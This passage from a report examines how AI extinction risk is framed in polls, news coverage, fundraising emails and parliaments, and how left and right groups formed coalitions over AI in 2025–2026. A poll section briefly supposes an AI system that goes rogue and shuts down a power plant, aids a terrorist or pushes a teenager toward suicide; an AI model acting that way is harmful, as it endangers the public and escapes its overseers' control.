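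A full argument may persuade people more than a headline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people before and after a book talk at Harvard in March 2026, and those who knew least about the subject changed their views most. But the study matched only 89 people across the two surveys, all of whom had chosen to attend, and it had no control group.

Warnings about extinction do worse when the aim is to get people to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, describes a preregistered trial that Social Change Lab, a British research group, ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about one of several harms from AI, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. Environmental damage scored 100 on the resulting index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. The index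 appears to set the most mobilising harm at 100, so 14 is a relative score, not the percentage of readers who were willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) had already argued that campaigners should lead with nearby harms because these mobilise people better. The trial supports that advice for recruiting activists. But a poll respondent who would never sign a petition about extinction may still want a law to prevent it, and a legislator may count that opinion.

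British dial tests found a similar weakness. *UK Compass*, a study of 2,774 adults by the research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, used data from December 2025 to test five policy messages on a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. The message about keeping AI under human control and preventing "runaway risks" finished lowest, at 66.1. A message about letting an independent regulator test, audit and switch off unsafe systems finished at 72.2. The two have much the same purpose, but the regulator message specifies an institution and its powers. In a focus group, one parent called the existential argument "scaremongering" and compared it to the fuss before the year 2000. The message about human control did better after people had thought about it, and one of the most worried groups of voters rated it 77 once the recording had ended.

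### Populist wording and support for policy

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative American think tank, surveyed almost 6,200 voters, with large samples in five Republican-leaning states and Michigan (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*). Respondents read hostile and enthusiastic quotations about AI from five public figures, in random order and without being told who had said them. The table gives their answers. The shares who disagreed with the first two quotations in the table come from The Washington Stand, a conservative news site.

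| Who said it | What the quotation argues | Agree | Disagree | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% | 8% | +52 |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against the working man and installs a rich elite | 44% | 18% | +26 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Faster scientific progress will greatly improve life | 38% | 18% | +20 |
| David Sacks, investor and White House adviser | The US must cut red tape so its companies win | 35% | 21% | +14 |
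| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% | 31% | +1 |

Hawley's quotation is an almost pure example of the elites-as-culprits frame, and it drew more agreement than any statement in favour of the industry. But 38 percent of voters were neutral on it, and the Pope's call for conscience, which blames nobody, drew much more agreement, though it is also hard to disagree with. Toscano and Stone report agreement for voters as a whole, not by party, so Hawley's result could hide a wide partisan gap.

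The test provides little evidence about executives as messengers, because voters didn't see the speakers' names and none of the three men from the tech industry was issuing a warning. Altman's relative success shows that voters like the prospect of scientific progress, but his words might have done less well if they had known who said them.

In December 2025, Blue Rose Research, which tests messages for their effect on support for Democrats, asked 6,265 people whether America was "rigged for the elite" or mostly fair to those who work hard. "Rigged" was the choice of 64 percent of respondents, 88 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 41 percent of Trump voters. The two groups were less divided when asked about AI in March 2026. Among Harris voters, 67 percent wanted the government to put help for displaced workers first, even if that limited tech companies' profits. Among Trump voters,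 50 percent agreed and 24 percent preferred incentives for the companies. Many Trump voters who don't think the whole economy is unfair may therefore still accept limits on AI companies.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that argues for productivity growth through technology, objected strongly to these questions. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* calls the Blue Rose work a Democratic messaging document, and some of its criticisms are right. The choice about workers was lopsided, because companies lost some profit under one option and Americans lost their jobs under the other. People who want both innovation and help for workers had no suitable answer except "not sure", which 22 percent chose. The poll therefore exaggerates how many voters would give up growth to restrain companies. But Harris and Trump voters answered the same question, so its wording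 does less to explain the narrow gap between them.

ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of priming respondents with talk of a rigged economy and then treating their agreement as confirmation. The phrase about stacking the deck appears in Blue Rose's commentary, and the question about rigging offered a "mostly fair" alternative. Blue Rose asked that question in a different survey, three months before the AI questions, so it can't have affected the answers to them. ITIF makes a stronger argument that Blue Rose conflates the cost of living with AI. The claim that voters see "one unified threat" goes further than the data, since the question about rigging did not mention AI.

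The complaint about selective figures is weaker. ITIF says Blue Rose buried the finding that 44 percent were optimistic about AI's development and 41 percent pessimistic, while promoting the finding that 69 percent thought an AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. Both findings are on the same slide. ITIF does not mention another question on that slide, about AI's long-term impact on society, to which 18 percent gave an optimistic answer and 39 percent a pessimistic one.

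*UK Compass* found that anger at billionaires crosses party lines in Britain. In its poll, 63.5 percent preferred to "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires", while 27.1 percent preferred to support business and engineers to drive growth. Green supporters chose the billionaire option by 90 to 6 and supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, by 55 to 34, while Conservatives split 47 to 49. *UK Compass* recommends presenting AI regulation as a way to rein in billionaires. But neither option mentioned AI, and naming particular billionaires could undo the cross-party appeal, since 44 percent of Reform voters and 3 percent of Green voters viewed Musk favourably.

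In one of the British dial tests, a message about workers cast global corporations as the villain, accusing them of wanting to replace British workers with AI and pocket the profits. At that point, two groups with little interest in politics or AI moved their dials below neutral, to 47.5 and 48.9, before recovering. *UK Compass* interprets the fall as dislike of the prospect rather than the message, but it treats a similar dip after the long-term risk message as disagreement. Dial readings alone can't show whether people disliked the prospect or disagreed with the message. A villain also wasn't necessary among the messages tested, since the proposal for an independent regulator won over every group without one.

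### Effects on votes

A popular position helps pass a law only if legislators expect it to affect their own electoral prospects. Toscano and Stone tested whether positions on AI affect support for candidates. They randomly assigned each respondent a hypothetical congressional candidate, Democratic or Republican, who held one position on AI. The candidate supported making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres. Respondents then said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

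Supporting liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting limits on state regulation hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, among voters who leaned toward either party. Republicans in blue states preferred candidates who supported such limits. The results are a problem for an industry that relies on safe Republican seats, since incumbents there have the most to fear from a primary challenge.

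Random assignment makes the comparison between positions fair, but people can still mispredict their own votes, and Toscano and Stone advise taking the reported shifts "with a grain of salt". Respondents also considered a single issue, whereas real candidates have a record and a party. Blue Rose ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues in importance in early 2026, although AI had risen more than any other issue over the previous year.

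None of the candidates took a position on catastrophic risk. In a separate question, though, 69 percent of voters supported heavy penalties if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Seventy percent supported them if a system gave instructions to a terrorist, the same share as if it persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide. Voters may rarely think about catastrophe, but when given a specific case, they are as ready to punish the company as they are for harm to a child.

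Blue Rose showed people political videos and measured how much each one raised support for Democrats. Across more than 1,000 videos tested between January 2025 and March 2026, populist messages about AI did better than those on other topics. The example it gives says corporations will fire everyone and keep the profits, then promises guaranteed jobs, healthcare and housing paid for by companies and billionaires. The ad also says AI is projected to eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. ITIF is right that mainstream economic research does not support that number, and an accurate version might persuade fewer people.

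Even a perfectly honest version of the advertisement would be a problem for safety laws. It proposes no rules for frontier AI, and it succeeds by moving votes from one party to the other. A Democratic campaign wants that, but it gives Republican legislators a reason to see the subject as a weapon against them. A frame that wins an election for one party can therefore make it harder to build a cross-party coalition afterwards.

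The research lacks an experiment that tells voters which party supports a safety bill and then measures their support for it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), a preregistered American study, some participants learned about Democratic candidates using AI to deceive voters, and others learned about Republicans doing so. The study varied which party misused AI, not which party wanted to regulate it. In one group of 1,477 respondents who strongly favoured Republicans, about 41 percent agreed that development of powerful AI should stop immediately for the time being.

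Two trials registered in 2026 deal with economic identity and wealth, but the registry lists no results for either. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, planned to have some participants reflect on their economic group and others on their cultural group before they answered questions about AI policy. With 600 to 800 participants, the trial could reliably detect only fairly large differences between the two identities' effects on responses. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to tell half of 1,500 participants that AI may raise the returns to assets that mostly belong to the wealthy. Participants would learn this after answering the questions about regulating AI, so the trial can test its effect on views about taxing wealth but not about regulating AI.

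## How do the media and politicians describe the people behind AI?

Most voters hear warnings about AI from reporters and politicians, who choose whom to quote and how to describe them. News coverage mostly quotes people from technology companies. Since 2023, critics on the left and the right have called these people's warnings marketing, a bid for favorable rules or the work of rich donors. Some Democratic politicians now describe AI as a project of billionaires, although they still rarely mention it. Researchers have counted these descriptions in news, emails and speeches, but do not seem to have matched them with legislators' votes.

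### Whom journalists quote

Executives were prominent in AI coverage well before ChatGPT. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) examines eight months of reporting by six British outlets. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was six times the share that relied on government sources and nearly twice the share that relied on academic ones. Elon Musk appeared in 12 percent of the articles.

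Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found a similar imbalance in the *New York Times*. In a sample of its AI articles from January to March 2024, 67 percent of the people quoted worked in commercial technology, and only 3.5 percent of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. The newspaper called people from the industry "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". In Britain, the group Rootcause analysed about 1,000 articles and found no civil society voice among the 25 most quoted people and organisations, according to Progress' *Sunak’s AI Safety Summit*. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reviews the wider research and also concludes that industry sources tend to lead the coverage.

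Journalists therefore tend to present company people as the authorities on AI, which fits the elites-as-messengers frame. But these counts cover all AI news, including product launches, so they don't show who speaks in articles about catastrophe. They also group executives who are selling a product with employees who think it is dangerous. Both kinds of people issued warnings in September 2026. None of the counts has a separate figure for workers, although trade unions have complained about being left out.

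### Extinction in left-wing and right-wing news

Catastrophic risk is a small part of AI news. A University of Nottingham blog post counted about 200 items on AI and existential risk in British newspapers between 2007 and 2023. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles from 27 countries and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise and classify the harms each reported. Half of the articles that reported harm mentioned social damage such as job losses or political deception. Existential risk, which included losing control of AI systems, appeared in 7.2 percent worldwide and 9.0 percent in Europe.

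Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-wing ones, in 9.1 percent of articles compared with 6.8 percent. The measurement is rough, since GPT-4o put about 15 percent of the harms in a plainly wrong category when tested against human judgments. The researchers could not retrieve most of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls. The sample also has nothing in French or German, so it is a poor guide to most of the European press.

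The same researchers looked more closely at American outlets in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second paper from the same project. They used political ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check to sort 7,893 articles from 69 outlets. When writing about the safety of AI systems, right-wing outlets focused on extinction and loss of control, while left-wing outlets wrote about unreliable systems, such as a chatbot with "crude guardrails". The paper supports this contrast with selected quotations rather than counts, and only about 460 of the articles came from right-wing outlets.

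Misuse of AI appeared in 43 percent of right-wing articles and 36 percent of left-wing ones, but the two sides worried about different kinds of misuse. Right-wing outlets accused the government of making AI "woke" or using it to remove conservative opinions from the internet. Left-wing outlets worried about AI spreading far-right propaganda, and very few of their articles mentioned AI helping terrorists with biological weapons. Readers on each side mostly saw warnings that their political opponents might misuse AI. A conservative who dislikes "the elites behind AI" may therefore mean progressive officials and journalists, while a progressive may mean Musk.

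Liberal outlets such as *The Guardian* were also more negative about AI than conservative ones such as *The Wall Street Journal* in a study of 7,840 articles from 2019 to 2021, which used software to count positive and negative words (PsyPost, *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence*, 2023). This is compatible with the right mentioning extinction more often, since a newspaper can praise AI in its business pages and still carry an occasional alarming story. In Britain, the 2018 study found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed ethics. Roe and Perkins read 671 British headlines from early 2023 for *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’* and found that coverage varied between promise and danger, with no strong evidence of polarisation.

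None of these studies records whether journalists treated catastrophic risk as fact, hype or self-interest, so an article that quotes a warning to mock it could count as coverage of existential risk. The most relevant evidence is a close reading of three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, its co-author João Magalhães rejects the claim that journalists have systematically hyped AI. The newspapers often compared AI with nuclear weapons, but their most common assumption was that AI's impact is unavoidable and its course uncertain. Magalhães thinks this still served the large technology companies, because it gave little space to people who wanted to resist the technology.

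Academic methods may also overlook the people behind AI. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, sorted British coverage of generative AI by how it described the technology, its novelty, the experience of using it and its merits. The model has no category for who owns or profits from the technology.

| Study | Period and sample | Method |
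|---|---|---|
| Oxford Internet Institute | Eight months of coverage, published 2018; six UK outlets | Analysis of topics and sources |
| PsyPost | 2019–21; 7,840 articles | Software counts of emotional words |
| University of Manchester | June 2020–September 2023; three newspapers in the US, the Netherlands and Brazil | Analysis of themes and language |
| Allaham and colleagues, global | January 2022–October 2024; 16,312 articles reporting harms, 27 countries | GPT-4o classified harms, checked against 1,060 human labels |
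| Allaham and colleagues, United States | January 2022–October 2024; 7,893 articles, 69 outlets | GPT-4o sorted harms into seven categories |
| Roe and Perkins | January–May 2023; 671 UK headlines | Thematic analysis |
| Graves-Sandriman | March–December 2023; 240 UK articles | Close reading of 20, word counts in all |
| Barakat | January–March 2024; *New York Times* | Count of people quoted and mentioned |

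The research doesn't test whether coverage changes votes. Allaham and colleagues suggest that politicised reporting could hinder AI regulation, but they measured only the reporting. Even the link between coverage and public opinion is uncertain, since right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often in 2022–24, yet Republicans were less worried about AI than Democrats in 2026. The survey experiments with extinction headlines tested the public, not legislators. Testing the effect on votes would be difficult because newspapers and politicians on the same side respond to the same events and to each other.

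### Marketing, capture or donors' money

In 2023, hundreds of researchers, executives and investors signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. By the end of the year, most of the hostile interpretations of warnings about AI risk were circulating.

Some commentators treat the warnings as hype. In *The AI Safety Summit was undermined by sci-fi catastrophism*, published on the British site ConservativeHome, Kuszynski (2023) wrote that people in Silicon Valley had pushed the idea of existential risk and that the summit's focus on it was "a waste of time", though she still thought AI posed serious risks. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept after the September warnings, Lennard (2026) made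 a similar argument from the American left. She called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" and asked whether it was another way to attract investment.

Lennard also notes that AI stocks had fallen in the days after the warnings, which counts against the investment theory. A few days of trading can't settle the matter, because a company might still gain in the long run from a reputation for building something powerful. Lennard says her argument about distraction holds whatever the motives behind the warnings. It does depend on attention to extinction crowding out other concerns, and experiments on the public have found little sign of that.

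The accusation of regulatory capture also comes from both sides. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 civil society groups, trade unions and experts wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They complained that the summit concentrated on remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations" that wanted to shape the rules, according to EM360Tech's *Why the UK's AI Safety Summit Failed Before it Started*. Computer Weekly reported that the signatories saw the event as a closed shop. On the right, Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, accused "the Elitist Media" of campaigning for regulatory capture by echoing fears of an apocalypse. Bonilla writes for NewsBusters, a site run by the Media Research Center, a conservative press-monitoring group.

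These two accusations sound alike but lead to different votes. The letter's signatories wanted wider participation in making the rules. One of them, Adam Cantwell-Corn of the campaign group Connected by Data, told PoliticsHome that different communities should have "an equal seat at the table". A legislator who agrees can support a safety bill after adding unions or consumer groups to the process. Bonilla objected to the campaign for rules itself, and a legislator who agrees with him will probably vote no. A sponsor could therefore satisfy the left's complaint by amending the bill, but is unlikely to satisfy the right's that way.

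A third version casts wealthy donors as the villains. *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* (Orlowski, 2023), published in the populist British magazine *Spiked*, claimed that well-funded "cultists" had influence with Western political elites and were giving them notions of AI taking over the world. Lennard comes close to a left-wing version when she says that the same people probably profit from both AI and investment in AI safety. She is more interested in the profits, while Orlowski is more interested in the gullibility of politicians. Technology donors' heavy spending suggests that money helped the idea spread, but donors also fund causes they sincerely believe in, and a well-funded warning can be correct.

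These are individual columns, so they show that each reading exists on both sides but not how common it is. In September 2026 the press was also criticized. The technology writer Bode (2026) said in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that the industry had persuaded reporters to repeat "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish", which is close to Bonilla's complaint about the television networks. In *The Irish Times*, Linehan's *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026) argued more mildly that the coverage had left readers short of answers. In 2023 such suspicions came mainly from columnists and campaigners arguing about a summit. By September 2026 the president was calling the danger a hoax, so a Republican legislator who repeated the suspicions was agreeing with the party's leader.

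### Billionaires in fundraising emails

In the populist reading, AI serves a small group of oligarchs who use it to get richer and control everyone else. It is based on concerns about power and money rather than doubts about the warning. This version of the elites-as-culprits frame became prominent among Democratic politicians in 2025.

Free Systems' *AI is the Democratic Party's Next Villain* examines about 280,000 fundraising emails that American candidates have sent since 2017, from an archive kept by Derek Willis. Campaigns constantly test such emails, so the wording shows what their staff think will get supporters to donate. Around 5 percent of Democratic emails mentioned billionaires in 2017 and 2018. The share reached about 14 percent in 2019, when Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders were running for president, and fell back to 4 or 5 percent under Joe Biden. It rose above 20 percent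 after January 2025, when technology executives sat in the front row at Donald Trump's inauguration and Musk began cutting government agencies. It has since fallen to around 15 percent and stayed there. Nearly all the mentions are hostile.

Only about 0.7 percent of Democratic emails in 2026 were substantively about AI, though that was triple the share a year earlier. The Republican share was also rising but lagged behind. Nearly 40 percent of the Democratic members of Congress whose emails are in the archive mentioned AI at least once, many without making it the subject of an appeal. The most left-wing members mentioned it more than ten times as often as centrists did, and it appeared in over 7 percent of Warren's emails.

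Of the 73 AI emails in 2026, 63 presented AI as a threat. The largest group, 26 percent, described it as an instrument of money, oligarchy and corruption. Data centres and their energy costs came second, the Trump administration's use of AI third, and jobs fourth, at 12 percent. Free Systems concludes that AI was entering Democratic language as the latest thing billionaires were doing, rather than as a jobs or safety issue.

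The ranking is uncertain because 26 percent of 73 emails is only 19. The analyst read all 73, then had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sort them by topic, and another reader might have sorted some differently. The archive also misses some politicians, and the emails go to potential donors, who care more about politics than most voters do. The rise in hostility to billionaires is much more certain because it appears across thousands of emails.

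Democrats had someone to blame before they had a remedy for catastrophic risk, which matters for safety laws. A person who thinks AI companies have too much power may want higher taxes, antitrust cases or fewer data centres without ever thinking about testing whether a model can help make weapons. A sponsor could use that anger to build support for a safety bill, but the emails contain little sign that anyone had tried.

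This reading also has supporters on the right, such as Senator Josh Hawley. But Republican emails attacking technology companies peaked around 2021, when the main complaint was censorship on social media, and Free Systems says the anger never produced a clear policy agenda. This is the closest thing in the data to a test of whether such language leads to laws, and the result is discouraging.

### AI and workers in 33 parliaments

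Right-wing populists elsewhere have mostly not joined in. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, searched 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 for passages about AI and work. They used a language model to code whether a speaker presented AI as a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted done, and checked its coding. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55 percent supported adoption and investment, and 22 percent supported regulation or restriction.

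The radical left most clearly favoured restricting AI, while greens divided evenly between restricting and promoting it. Social democrats saw threats and opportunities about equally but leaned towards adoption. Radical-right parties joined conservatives and liberals in favouring adoption, even though earlier research had linked exposure to automation with voting for the radical right. Their voters' insecurity had not turned into hostility to AI. A campaign against AI elites may therefore find fewer right-wing partners in Europe than Hawley's example suggests.

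The speeches are about AI and work, not catastrophic risk, and fewer than 1 percent of all speeches in 2026 were on that topic. A member who praises AI in a debate may also still vote to regulate it.

Chueri and Törnberg also found that, after controlling for party family, country and year, governing parties were more likely to describe AI as an opportunity, while opposition parties were more likely to describe it as a threat and call for regulation. Free Systems suspects a similar pattern in the United States, where Republican attacks on technology companies peaked around 2021 and Democratic attacks on billionaires in 2025, each soon after the party had lost the White House. Some of the Democrats' hostility to AI companies may therefore fade if they win back the White House, which is when they would be best placed to pass a law.

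## Which groups on the left and right have joined forces over AI risk?

Outside legislatures, American campaigners from the left and right have worked together on AI since late 2025. Nationalist broadcasters, trade unions, evangelical leaders and parents' groups have signed the same declarations as researchers who fear human extinction. They agree that AI companies need outside control, but they agree much less about who should exercise it.

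### Six factions

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts the people trying to shape American AI policy into six factions. The guide is a useful starting point, but Kate Gage wrote it with progressives in mind. She runs the Higher Ground Institute, which describes its work as helping progressive organisations use new technology.

The table combines Gage's descriptions with the arguments that each faction's supporters usually make. It leaves out her sixth faction, the Pragmatists, who shape the text of bills but do not campaign.

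| Faction | The danger | Who is to blame | Laws it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | Rules that protect established firms and help China | Regulators and safety campaigners | One federal law that overrides the states |
| AI Safety | Catastrophe from advanced AI | Frontier companies racing one another | Binding rules for those companies, backed by both parties |
| AI Ethics | Bias and discrimination | Companies that build and use unfair systems | Protection against discrimination by software |
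| AI Populists | Concentrated wealth and power | Tech oligarchs | Pauses on data centres, taxes on AI use, antitrust cases |
| MAGA Populists | Harm to children, families and local communities | A small, unaccountable elite | Limits on chatbots for minors and on data centres |

The factions use the same words to mean different things, according to Gage's September edition. "Safety" means preventing extinction to one faction, preventing bias to another and protecting children to MAGA Populists, while the Tech Right considers it a cover for regulatory capture. "Accountability" can mean testing models or sending subpoenas. People who tell a pollster they want AI safety may have quite different bills in mind.

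Gage's account of the midterms covers the right in the least detail, describing MAGA Populists as voters who turned against data centres and as candidates whom other factions courted. Conservatives also have their own organisations, such as the Institute for Family Studies and Humans First, led by the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* adds that their proposals are sometimes vague, particularly on labour, an awkward subject for Republicans. It counts governors such as Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah among the critics, so the faction is broader than the name "MAGA Populists" suggests.

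Some of this anger predates the argument over AI. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* puts Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen and Senator Ted Cruz on one side and Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Tucker Carlson on the other. The two sides had already quarreled over visas for foreign workers.

Unions don't fit well into Gage's factions, and churches have no faction. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), for example, helps fund Guardrails Alliance, which Gage counts among the AI Populists. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the AFT also trains teachers to use AI in partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

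### The Statement on Superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists widely agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". An introductory note described superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The note listed concerns including economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties, national security and extinction, any one of which could be a signatory's reason for signing.

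Hundreds of public figures signed a petition for a ban on AI "superintelligence" at its launch, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). Steve Bannon, Trump's former aide, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck came from the populist right. The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also lists Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. The scientists included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, also signed.

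The Americans on the left that the organisers publicised were mostly establishment Democrats, and none were union leaders. But Ekō, a progressive petition group, collected 5,000 signatures for the same petition.

The signatories gave very different reasons for supporting the same two conditions, and they did not all interpret them the same way. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads". Russell denied that the proposal was a ban "in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures, although the text uses the word "prohibition".

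The organisers left out almost everything that might have divided the statement's signatories. The text does not specify who would enforce the prohibition, which systems would be close enough to superintelligence to be covered, or how anyone would measure consensus or buy-in. It does not mention China or any company or executive. The statement therefore brought the populist right together with Democrats without framing elites as the culprits.

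Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, attacked these omissions. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the statement, describes the dispute in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball argued that a prohibition would work only with global coordination, and that a body strong enough to impose it would itself be dangerous. He also did not see how existing research could continue if superintelligence first had to be shown to be safe.

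The writer Scott Alexander replied that people can agree on an aim first and work out plans afterwards. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, argued that campaigners were right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a child labour law is far easier to implement. Tegmark's comparison is a fair defence of a petition, but a legislator drafting a bill must settle Ball's questions, which would split the signatories.

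The 2025 statement was a compromise between the two best-known letters of 2023. The Future of Life Institute's letter that March, which Musk signed, demanded an immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, organised a one-sentence warning about extinction that proposed no policy, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei could sign it. Neither is among the notable signatories listed in 2025. Heads of the leading AI companies had been the main messengers for the 2023 sentence, while the 2025 organisers relied on scientists, clergy and celebrities.

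In a poll the institute published with the statement, 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark's conclusion that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" goes beyond this result, because the 95 percent must include people who would accept fast development under some rules, and probably some who had no opinion.

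### Joint campaigns in 2026

The next alliance was broader. In early January 2026, about 90 political and community leaders met in a New Orleans hotel without knowing who else would be there. They included church leaders, union representatives, progressives who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president, and MAGA commentators. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) reprints part of a report on the meeting.

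On March 4, 2026, the Future of Life Institute released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Its endorsers included the AFT, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. Child-safety groups such as Parents RISE! and the Heat Initiative also endorsed it, as did PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaign against the development of superintelligence. Bannon, Beck, Rice and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader endorsed it as individuals.

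*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has 33 principles, enough to include something for almost everyone. It repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence, with the same two conditions. It also calls for tests of chatbots' effects on mental health, broadly shared prosperity, protection for religious practice and no legal personhood for AI. Some principles clearly treat elites as culprits. They oppose monopolies, bailouts and companies' undue influence over the rules that govern them, and demand criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children.

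In a poll of 1,004 likely voters published with the text, 73 percent wanted to protect children from manipulative AI, and 69 percent wanted to prohibit superintelligence until it is proven safe. The organisers chose the questions, so the four-point gap is more informative than the level of support. The gap suggests that prohibiting superintelligence, the extinction lobby's main demand, was not the hardest part of the package to win support for.

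The Future of Life Institute also began an advertising campaign, worth up to $8 million, in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) says the campaign aimed to take the debate out of Washington and Silicon Valley. In March DeSantis ordered Florida agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI. The institute was founded to reduce extreme risks, but it formed this partnership with a Republican governor through child protection.

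Other campaigns stayed mostly on one side. On April 16, leaders of many of the largest unions joined Sanders to denounce "AI oligarchs" (Axios 2026, *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*). In October, Guardrails Action told politicians in a letter that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations (Gold 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). The Center for AI Safety's autumn campaign, Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, avoided party politics by recruiting popular video creators.

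Unions were divided over these campaigns. Data centres employ many electricians, plumbers and carpenters, and in March North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI. Mills Rodrigo reports that after an electricians' union official defended data centres in the *New York Times*, Tyler Turner, who leads a union of office workers, argued that labour should unite against them. The AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, appeared at an event where Sanders unveiled a bill for a national moratorium on building data centres, but her union does not support a moratorium.

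Humans First calls for an "America First AI policy", and in August Kremer began a national bus tour called the "Data Center Revolt". *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'* (Parks, 2026) describes her complaint that residents subsidise wealthy corporations without having a say. Liberals with anti-Trump signs had turned up at the group's protests in July. *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion* (Curtis, 2026) then alleged that the left was behind the rebellion.

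Chris Barron, the spokesman for Humans First, had campaigned for Trump in 2016 and said the movement had grown by converting people. *AI scrambles the political map* (Axios, 2026) quotes sources familiar with the administration as saying that nobody in Humans First had any influence in the White House. Whether or not Curtis is right about the network, the liberals' presence gave conservatives a reason to dismiss the group. Joining forces in public can therefore hurt the side whose party is in power more than it helps.

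### What unites them

The groups joined for different reasons. Unions fear job losses, and parents' groups want to protect children. Evangelicals such as Kim and Moore talk about human flourishing and morality, while former officials such as Mullen give the alliance authority on national security. The alliance's organizers worry mostly about extinction, a fear their new allies do not necessarily share, as The Philadelphia Inquirer noted in April.

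Hostility to tech elites is the closest thing these groups have to a common motive. In June The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) found that critics from Bannon to Sanders had varied reasons but all believed Silicon Valley's ultrawealthy would profit at the expense of the middle and working classes. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, used similar language when he launched the Declaration, warning of power in the hands of "a handful of billionaires and their machines". He had not relied on this language five months earlier for the Statement on Superintelligence, which the billionaire Richard Branson signed.

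The groups also mean different people by "elites". At the union event, Sanders named Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Larry Ellison as rich men who want to replace workers. He did not name Altman or Amodei, who are less familiar to voters. According to Founding Fuel's *Who Will Win the MAGA Crown?*, Bannon's wing of the right worries that unelected corporate elites are weakening national sovereignty, and it opposes skilled-worker visas as a favour to Big Tech. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a joint "transhumanist project" to supplant the family.

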